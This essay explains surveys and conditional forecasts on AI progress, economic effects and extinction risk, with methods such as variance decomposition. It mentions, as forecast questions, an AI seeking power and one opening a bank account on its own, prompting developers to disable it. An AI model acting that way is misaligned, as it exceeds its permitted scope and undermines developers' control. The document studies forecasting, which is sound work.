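| AI kills over a million people and the response is inadequate (by 2050) | Tree | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, money, the internet, housing or work (by 2030) | Tree | 3.55% | 1.26% |
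| Revenue from deep learning, the main technique in modern AI, doubles every two years (to 2030) | Tree | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power (by 2050) | Tree | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think an extinction-level pathogen will be feasible and cheap (by 2030) | Tree | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention (by 2070) | Tree | 0.54% | 10.19% |
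| No aligned AGI exists (by 2070) | Tree | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence (by mid-2027) | Platform | 0.28% | Not asked |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test (by 2030) | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI outscores graduate students in an exam designed to favour them (by 2040) | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Most of the superforecasters' favourite questions are about serious harm, a means of causing it, or an AI system that has already tried to gain power. This fits what Rosenberg and colleagues found among sceptics. The experts cared most about whether anyone had solved alignment. Popular questions on forecasting platforms are more often about whether AI will reach a milestone, such as making a feature film from a prompt or beating a top chess player. The superforecasters scored both of these questions at 0.00%.

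Several of the best tree questions also combine two conditions, such as a disaster and a poor response to it. A disaster alone might make the future safer by prompting governments to act, and adding the poor response rules out that interpretation. CX had specified a poor response for the question about people being shut out of voting or travel, but the written question left it out, so each rater had to guess what the response would be. Will Aldred, a reader, asked the Forecasting Research Institute why experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if this happened as if it didn't, since such a warning might prompt people to take the danger seriously. The researchers replied that very few experts had answered and that this kind of warning might not provoke much reaction. They added that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration would have become less worried after warnings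 that involved mass deaths or great damage.

CX's questions topped all four rankings, which covered earlier and later questions for each group. This suggests that much of the method's success depended on one good interview, although no difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

### Informative according to whom?

The tree questions had an advantage in this comparison because the superforecasters' one-minute ratings helped decide which of them went forward, whereas the researchers chose platform questions mainly for their popularity. Two tree questions got through by a random draw from those that had done badly in the first round, and they scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best platform questions. The result therefore supports interviewing experts and then filtering their questions, but it doesn't show that unfiltered expert questions are better than popular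 ones.

Some high scores also depend on one person. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut people out of activities such as voting and travel, but would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did. Half of this person's forecast of extinction therefore came from that possibility, and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. Without this answer, the question's average score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, but the average tree question due by 2030 would still score six or seven times as high as the average platform question.

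A bigger problem is that the scores measure only how much people expect to learn, which they can misjudge, as some did in the adversarial collaboration. In the one-minute round, every superforecaster who rated the question about deep-learning revenue gave answers implying it had no value, but in the longer survey it ranked second among the questions due by 2030. Two superforecasters also roughly quadrupled their forecasts of extinction between July 2023 and spring 2024, before any of the questions was due. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the same people again once the 2030 questions have resolved. That would show whether they had correctly predicted their own reactions, but not whether those reactions had made their forecasts about 2100 more accurate.

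Other raters might also have reached a different conclusion. The experts rated only two platform questions, but they found one, about AI outscoring graduate students, more informative than three of the five later tree questions they rated. They also found the later questions far more informative than those due by 2030, at 5.9% of the maximum score compared with 0.63%. If they are right, the most informative questions will not resolve for decades.

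### Whose breakdown of the problem?

In the interviews, each expert broke the problem down differently. The ratings lost this structure, because everyone judged the questions separately, and the superforecasters' tree combined questions from three interviewees. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay based on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, raises the same objection as Molly, that a shared list of questions imposes one breakdown of the subject on everyone.

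The essay's two characters, Arjun and Bernice, show how much a shared list might miss. Suppose both put the risk of some catastrophe at 20%. Both also think the government has a 50% chance of mishandling the next pandemic and the same chance of mishandling the next major cyberattack. Arjun thinks both responses depend on the same institutional competence, so the government will fail at both or neither. Bernice thinks the two outcomes are independent.

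| Chance of catastrophe | Arjun | Bernice |
|---|---|---|
| Government mishandles both | 28% | 36% |
| Government mishandles only one | Impossible | 20% |
| Government mishandles neither | 12% | 4% |

If a survey has separate questions about the pandemic and the cyberattack, both experts will answer each with 28% if the government mishandles the event and 12% if it doesn't. Neither question will have any value of discrimination, yet the experts' forecasts would be eight points apart if the government mishandled both events.

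Asking about every combination, as McCaslin and colleagues did with four questions, would expose this disagreement. But the number of combinations doubles with each new question, so with ten questions each person would have to forecast the catastrophe 1,024 times. Asking about every combination also wouldn't help if the list omitted a concept that one person considered essential.

The essay's remedy, like Molly's, is for each person to forecast on the other's tree. Arjun and Bernice could then compare whole models and see whether they disagreed about how likely the events were, how much each one mattered, or which ones tended to happen together. Each might also find something in the other's tree that they had never considered. This seems a better way to understand two people in depth, but it would be hard to use with hundreds, because their trees might have few questions in common.

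The essay doesn't report a trial of this exchange, but it describes a small test at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference. Half the people in a session wrote crux questions, and the other half judged them by making forecasts. The judges, who didn't know which questions came from people, rated those from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative on average. If larger tests confirm this, language models could greatly reduce the labour of tree studies, which McCaslin and colleagues consider the main practical problem. Experts in their study were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them.

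### What the public made of the questions

In August 2024 the institute put the ultimate question and four of the tree questions on Manifold and in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), along with questions about how each answer would change the chance of extinction, to see whether such technical questions would attract forecasters. Few people took part. The question about shutting down a power-seeking AI had 12 forecasters on Metaculus in October 2024 and eight traders on Manifold the following May. The question about AI making a film, which the superforecasters considered worthless as an indicator, had attracted 1,023 traders by the time of the study. Informative questions are not always popular, though older questions have had longer to attract people.

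The forecasts are weak evidence because so few people participated. The Metaculus forecast for *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, the public version of CX's first question, was 7.9% in January 2025, while five traders on Manifold put it at 34% that December. The Metaculus forecast on deep-learning revenue moved by 20 percentage points in one week in September 2025. The two sites roughly agreed about the power-seeking AI, at 70% and 66%, well above the superforecasters' 38%. The question's criteria may partly explain this, since an AI that opened a bank account on its own would meet them if its developers then tried to disable it.

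The user lbiii posted the ultimate question on Metaculus, where the median forecast was 1% in January 2025 and 2% in October. The January mean was 19.1%, so the upper half of that month's forecasts must have averaged at least 37%, which means the public forecasters were as divided as the invited ones.

The conditional forecasts on Manifold are the closest public equivalent to the study's trees, but by May 2026 only two people had traded on them. They gave extinction a 13% chance if deep-learning revenue kept doubling and 5% if it didn't, so their overall forecast had to lie between 5% and 13%. They also gave extinction a 45% chance if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if not, which puts the overall forecast between 13% and 45%. These ranges overlap only at 13%, which would require revenue to be certain to keep doubling and such a shutdown to be certain not to happen.

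## Panel surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public

The adversarial collaboration and the conditional trees each drew on a few dozen people, many of whom already had strong views about AI risk. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a much larger group for forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three surveys, or waves, in which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public took part. Most of the questions are about how fast AI will improve and spread, but an occasional wave covers its dangers. The institute plans to continue for at least three years. Its report *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, which was about AI's possible benefits.

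### Who takes part

The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues looked for people a government would be likely to consult, such as much-cited scientists, contributors to leading models and think-tank researchers. They listed about 4,000 people, of whom 280 (one in 14) took part. Others joined on the recommendation of people already invited.

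Experts who accept a survey invitation may differ from those who ignore it. In the first wave, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the target group, and only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. The researchers gave less weight to answers from overrepresented groups and more to the rest, which changed the two shares to 12% and 16% but hardly changed the forecasts. This weighting gave the survey better protection against a skewed sample than the 2022 tournament had, but it can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as an interest in forecasting.

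Each wave has five or six questions. For a yes-or-no event, panel members give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Someone whose 25th percentile is 9% thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the true figure will be below 9%. Panel members also explain their reasoning, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, while superforecasters spent 90 minutes. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters earn $1,000. The institute adds prizes for accuracy and for good explanations.

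### Asking the same people again

A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals changed their minds as well as whether average opinion moved. Surveys of different people can show only the latter. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a first-wave question about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panel members spread their probability over a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times, as reported in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

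| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. In the tournament, months of organised argument did little to move superforecasters towards the experts' view of extinction. Here they moved towards the experts without such argument, though on a much less remote question. News about AI is one possible reason. Another is that the institute had published the earlier results, so superforecasters could see that experts expected more than they did.

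The averages also hide individual changes in both directions. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, but 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Surveys of different people each time would have shown only the small net rise.

The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times are about two-thirds of the number at launch, and those who left might have changed their answers differently. The institute also considers this question too subjective to score, so the rise is evidence that opinions changed, but not that they became more accurate. It assesses accuracy using other questions, some of which it can now check. It plans to identify who forecasts well in the short run and then look at what those people expect in the long run.

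### Unsure, or in disagreement?

In the third wave, experts forecast what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. A quarter of them gave a median of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. This disagreement was about as large as individual experts' own uncertainty, since their 25th and 75th percentiles were typically 9% and 28%.

Murphy and colleagues separate these two sources of variation with the law of total variance:

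Total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's mean forecasts

They first fit a smooth curve to each person's three percentiles to get a mean and a variance for each person. They use a beta distribution for quantities with limits at both ends, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for those with a limit at only one end. They then mix everyone's curves into a single distribution and split its variance into the two parts.

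Suppose three people, Farah, Gil and Hana, answer the question about work hours. The last column shows the squared difference between each person's mean and the group's mean of 20%.

| | Mean forecast | Standard deviation | Own variance | Squared distance from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 10% | 5 points | 25 | 100 |
| Gil | 20% | 8 points | 64 | 0 |
| Hana | 30% | 10 points | 100 | 100 |
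| Average | 20% | | 63 | 66.7 |

The total variance is 63 + 66.7 = 129.7. Individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of it (63/129.7) and disagreement for the other 51%. Murphy and colleagues found the same proportions for the experts across all the questions that asked for a range.

The split is relative, so it doesn't measure how far apart people are. If Farah, Gil and Hana kept the same means, and so stayed equally far apart, but doubled their standard deviations, the average of their own variances would rise to 252 and disagreement would fall to 21% of the total.

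This matters when comparing experts with the public, because individual uncertainty explains only 37% of the variation in the public's forecasts. When asked what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide in 2030, disagreement made up 66% of the variation among the public and 47% among experts. Yet the middle half of the public's median forecasts covered 24 percentage points, from 5% to 29%, while the experts' covered 30 points, from 10% to 40%. Individual members of the public gave much narrower ranges, with typical lower and upper percentiles of 5% and 20%, compared with 8% and 35% for experts. So the public seems to have been more confident than the experts on this question, but not more divided.

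In their forecasts of work hours, experts were less sure and further apart the further ahead they looked. The standard deviation of the combined distribution was 5.7 points for 2025 and 22 points for 2030, and the share of the variation due to disagreement rose from 35% to 47%. But in forecasts of the percentage of drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, the share due to disagreement fell from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040.

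The split depends on some guesswork, because panelists give only the middle half of each range and the researchers infer the rest from a fitted curve. The inferred part includes the extreme values, to which variance is very sensitive. The written explanations are useful because the split doesn't show what people disagree about. One expert thought that the two and a half years since the release of ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five. Another looked at almost the same period, found the progress "qualitatively immense", and expected highly autonomous systems. A third felt torn between thinking that AI was overhyped and thinking that people were deluded to believe intelligence is special to living things.

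### How far apart the groups are

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts from 14 questions in which a higher or lower answer clearly means faster AI progress. The public expected slower progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts and faster progress in 21%, with no statistically significant difference in the rest. Superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts in 26% and faster progress in 4%, with no significant difference in 69%.

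These percentages exaggerate how unusual the public is, because small differences are easier to detect in a sample of 1,400 than in one of 60. Cliff's delta avoids this problem. It compares every possible pair of people from two groups, and equals the share of pairs in which the person from the first group gives the higher forecast minus the share in which the person from the second does. For experts and the public, the average was 16 percentage points. If ties are left out, this means a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time. For experts and superforecasters, the average was 9.8 points, which corresponds to about 55%. The public therefore expects slower change than experts do, but the two groups' views overlap heavily.

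The gaps can be large on particular questions. The first two rows of the table are from the launch report, the next two from the eighth wave, and the last from the ninth.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
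| Year when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Members who expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts on most questions, but they sometimes differed so widely that neither group can reliably stand in for the other. Superforecasters expected nearly twice the share of drug sales that experts did, but less than half as many driverless trips, which was fewer than even the public expected.

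The last row comes from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. Combined with the overall forecasts, this gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Panel members most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

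In the tournament, superforecasters were much less worried than AI experts about human extinction. In the panel, they are slightly more likely than experts to expect a disaster that kills 50 people or does very costly damage. The people and dates differ, but the comparison suggests that superforecasters' doubts are about whether AI will kill everyone and not about whether it will do serious harm. (Panel members also give much lower probabilities for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, whether they assume slow or rapid AI progress.)

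The public was about half as likely as the experts to expect a major harm event, but it was also less hopeful about AI's overall effect, so its low forecast of harm is unlikely to come from a high opinion of AI. The public may instead expect AI to do less of everything. For example, 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but only 49% of the public agreed. However, about two-thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful personal relationships, compared with 51% of superforecasters.

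An expert's profession gives little indication of their forecast. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found 32 significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the common belief that economists are especially sceptical about AI and company employees especially enthusiastic. But each profession had only 68 to 119 members, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences. Only 20 of the industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to reveal much about the staff of any one company.

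### What "AGI by 2050" means

In the eighth wave, the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Its definition of AGI required a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

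The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. The institute also asked when this would happen if it did, and the median years were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The headline date of 2050 is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who held the experts' median views would give a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance would not reach 50% until between 2050 and 2065.

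In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In the panel, they expected it three years earlier than experts. The tournament and the panel used different definitions of advanced AI, so these results don't prove that the two groups' views have converged.

The eighth wave also used METR's time-horizon benchmark, which rates AI models by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. Experts expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The groups' forecasts for those eight months were similar, but the public's median date for eight-hour tasks was seven years later than the experts'. Together, the public's answers imply that the time horizon would double in eight months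 and then take about a decade to complete less than one and a half further doublings. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other, but the public evidently did not expect the recent pace to last.

### Inside an AI company

Anthropic found a similar pattern, with a much wider gap, when it compared its employees with the public in August 2026. It published the results in October as *The AI Expectations Gap*. Of the 1,334 staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of 10,980 American adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. In a September survey of 7,613 adults, 44% expected the same.

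Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought a current system could design, conduct and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expected AI to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

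TecnoAndroid argues that if the staff's privileged access to models explained the gap, the two groups would also disagree about the present. That is reasonable, but staff who have watched several generations of models improve from the inside might learn more about the speed of progress than about what models can do now. Ordinary use of AI seems to matter too. The survey listed eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected AI to manage at least seven of them in 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. But people who expect a lot from AI may also be more likely to use it, and to take a job at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff also have a reason to be optimistic whether or not they are right, because the company's value depends on such expectations.

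The groups also disagreed about the economy. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that most Anthropic staff thought American unemployment would exceed 12% by 2030, while most American workers expected it to be about 8% or lower. Unemployment was 4.2% at the time. The staff's answers implied economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the public's implied 5.4%.

Yet the two groups seem to have similar views about how AI would affect unemployment. In both, people who thought AI would take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and NDTV reports that the link was about equally strong. On average, staff thought AI could do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers said 28%. The groups therefore resemble Ana and Ben, who disagree only about whether an event will happen. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from a pattern across many people rather than a conditional forecast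 from each of them. If the groups do share a view of AI's effect on unemployment, time should settle much of this dispute, but the same can't be said of the dispute about extinction.

### A share of votes or a probability

Anthropic's 91% and 39% are shares of people, but readers can easily mistake such figures for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute made a related mistake with a question from the panel's first wave.

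The question described three possible levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Under moderate progress, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take a person up to five days, and it can draft novels that a mainstream publisher would accept. Under rapid progress, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and it can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and do years of research in days, weeks or months. The institute asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened by the end of 2030. It will settle the question by asking the panel that December.

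The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues wrote in the first release of their report, in November 2025, that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario. They cited the figure to show that experts expected slower progress than the leaders of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

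Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario.

One critic worked through an example. Suppose that an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert thinks that 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, that 20% will choose the rapid scenario anyway. The expected share of votes is then

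0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The best answer is 36% under the squared-error rule that the panel uses for such estimates. Under an absolute-error rule, it would be 20%, because the expert thinks that share most likely. The same expert could therefore reasonably answer 36% or 20% while believing 23%.

Inferring a probability from an expected share is just as uncertain. With those assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% implies a probability of only about 4%. If the expert instead thought that 80% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario when it was right and 5% when it was wrong, the same answer would imply 24%. The expected share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if the forecaster is sure that everyone on the panel will judge correctly.

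It is also unclear whether respondents answered the question as written. The scenarios and rules ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. A footnote in the report described yet another version, the probability that panel members would choose each scenario. If the researchers could confuse these versions, members of the public could too. The institute had already dropped a question about AI in schools because people had interpreted it in opposite ways.

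Another complaint was that anyone who expected almost no progress had to treat the slow scenario as the closest match, so a high figure for slow progress did not mean that people expected everything in its description. One critic thought the slow scenario was already very ambitious, and that calling it "slow" might encourage people to see it as the minimum. The institute replied that the words "best matching" covered progress outside the range of the three scenarios, and that other questions let people express much lower expectations. It also said that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already arrived. But it agreed that it should have included "best matching" when reporting the results.

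The institute asked how the panel would vote because votes can be counted even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Such disagreement would make a plain forecast of "rapid progress" impossible to score. The researchers also argued that the method helps separate a stubborn person's own opinion from the judgement of the whole panel. If Bob will say that progress was rapid whatever happens, it is useful to ask him what the others will say. Critics answered that one number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. A forecast of 50% might come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who is sure about AI and thinks the panel will answer at random.

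One critic proposed first asking each person for their own probability, then asking them for a prediction about the panel. The institute could score that prediction. The 2022 tournament had taken a similar approach.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panel members would choose the rapid scenario. It maintained that the error had little effect on its main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence. That defence is fair for the comparison with company leaders. For instance, the median expert also expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, whereas Amodei had warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years.

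The error matters more for one comparison with the public. The public's average answer for the rapid scenario was 26%, slightly higher than the experts' 23%, although the public usually expected slower progress. Because these are predicted shares of votes, the difference may show only that the public expected the panel to be more divided. It would be a puzzling exception if the answers were probabilities. Someone with no idea how the panel would vote might give each scenario a third of the votes, which would raise the average for the rapid one.

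The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids part of the problem by asking for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, but the answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. An expert who was sure that AGI would arrive, but expected colleagues to argue for decades about whether it had, should have given a low probability.

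## Asking for forecasts under different scenarios

A forecast of American economic growth in 2050 also combines two beliefs, one about how capable AI will become and one about what capable AI would do to the economy. Researchers can separate them by describing several levels of AI progress and asking each person how likely each level is and how much growth they would expect under it. The answers can show whether two people disagree about the pace of progress, as Ana and Ben disagreed about the chance of C, or about the effects of that progress, like Carla and Dev.

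Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked such questions of 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took each person about eight hours. Its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030 closely resemble those in the panel survey, and share the drawback that people must predict which one a group of experts will choose. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, so a belief that adoption will be slow counts as a belief about AI's effects rather than about how fast AI advances.

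About 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two belonged to the group of famous economists the researchers had hoped to reach. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results.

### What rapid progress would add

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The table gives each group's median forecasts. Growth is the annual average over the five years before the date shown, and the labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one.

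| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth to 2030, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth to 2050, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth to 2050, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Adults in the labour force in 2050, rapid progress | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

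The economists' forecasts for each scenario are consistent with their overall forecast. Their median growth forecasts to 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighted by the average probabilities of the scenarios, these come to 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%, which is also their overall median.

In the rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, yet the median economist's growth forecast is less than a percentage point higher than their overall forecast. They most often cited slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and limited supplies of energy and chips. Even this small difference in growth would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than under the overall forecast.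 But no group's median forecast was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers have discussed.

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about ten million lost jobs by 2050 if progress is rapid. In the economists' median forecasts, the share of adults in the labour force falls from 62% now to 55% under rapid progress and to 59.2% under slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points is roughly 11 million people in a population of about 270 million adults, and they round this down to ten million. It is also 60% of the total fall under rapid progress, though they describe it as roughly half. The calculation assumes that AI displaces almost nobody in the slow scenario, and they acknowledge that the two scenarios could also differ in ways unrelated to AI.

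The economists were also much less sure about the rapid scenario than the medians suggest. When the researchers combined everyone's full range of forecasts, they got about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050.

### Splitting the variance four ways

Economists disagreed more about growth to 2030 when they all assumed rapid AI progress. The middle half of their overall growth forecasts ran from 2.0% to 3.0%, compared with 2.9% to 4.5% under rapid progress. This suggests that the pace of AI isn't their main disagreement, since assuming the same pace should then have brought their forecasts closer together.

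To measure this properly, the researchers extended the method that the panel survey used to separate individual uncertainty from disagreement. Let Y be the outcome, R whether progress is rapid, and I a forecaster picked at random. With E for an average and V for a variance,

V(Y) = E[V(Y|R, I)] + E[V(E[Y|R, I] | R)] + E[V(E[Y|R] | I)] + V(E[E[Y|R] | I])

The four terms are, in order, people's own uncertainty about what happens in a given scenario, their disagreement about what happens in it, their own uncertainty about which scenario will occur, and their disagreement about which will occur. The researchers treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario because people gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast. They inferred the rest and left out anyone whose answers implied a negative variance.

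They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters of growth to 2030.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 40% | 10% |
| Growth if progress is rapid | 8% | 6% |
| Growth if it is not | 2% | 2.4% |
| Overall forecast | 4.4% | 2.76% |

Both have a standard deviation of 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise. The calculation starts by pooling their views. Their average chance of rapid progress is 25%. A thinks it four times as likely as B does, so A's view gets four times the weight in that scenario, and pooled growth there is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. In the other scenario it is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%, which is 5.36 points lower. The four terms are then:

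1. Own uncertainty within a scenario: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
2. Disagreement about effects: 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19.
3. Own uncertainty about the pace: the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9, multiplied by 5.36², which is 4.74.
4. Disagreement about the pace: the variance of 40% and 10%, which is 0.15², multiplied by 5.36², which is 0.65.

A and B disagree more about the pace than about effects. The real economists were very different.

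| Share of total variance | A and B | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the pace | 78.4% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from individual forecasters' uncertainty. Of the variance due to disagreement, differences over AI's effects account for about 50 times as much as differences over the pace of AI progress when the forecasts are about growth. The ratio is even higher for the labour force. The pattern is the same for the AI experts, the superforecasters and the public.

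### Is the argument about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters mostly accept the same economic logic but differ over whether transformative AI will arrive. Published models partly support this. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but his estimate is for AI that can do a limited set of tasks. Models with explosive growth assume AI that can automate production and research. Karger and colleagues accept that these researchers partly agree about the mechanisms and are describing different technologies, but conclude from their own survey that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

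Their measure of "disagreement about effects" includes disagreements that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose one economist expects 1.5% growth without rapid progress and 2.5% with it, while another expects 3% and 4%. They agree that rapid progress would add a percentage point, but the method counts them as disagreeing in both scenarios. About two-thirds of the economists' disagreement about effects on growth to 2030, 10.5 of the 16.1 points, comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where arguments about trade or ageing may matter more than AI. The rapid scenario contributes the other 5.6 points, which is still far more than the 0.3 for pace, so the conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin.

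The 0.3% is also small because the economists didn't think, on average, that the pace of progress would change growth much. The term labelled "disagreement about the pace" is the variance of people's probabilities multiplied by the square of the difference that rapid progress makes to the pooled forecast. That difference was 5.36 points for A and B, but the published shares imply that it was only about one point for the economists. Even if half of them had been certain of rapid progress and half certain that it would not happen, this term would have added only about 0.24 to the variance, compared with 0.36 from disagreement about effects. The economists did disagree about the pace, with a quarter of them giving slow progress a probability of 60% or more and another quarter giving it less than 17%.

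A comparison with the panel survey suggests the same conclusion. In February 2026, panel members answered a shorter version of the questions. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, but the median growth forecast to 2030 was 2.5% in both.

Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario also misclassifies some disagreement about the pace. By a rough estimate from the published forecasts, this is about 1% of the total variance in growth to 2030, which is several times the 0.3% but far too little to reverse the result. A harder problem is that, when asked to assume rapid progress, one person may picture AI that barely meets the description while another pictures AI that goes far beyond it. The method would record this difference as disagreement about economics. The researchers think the effect was small, because respondents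 who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

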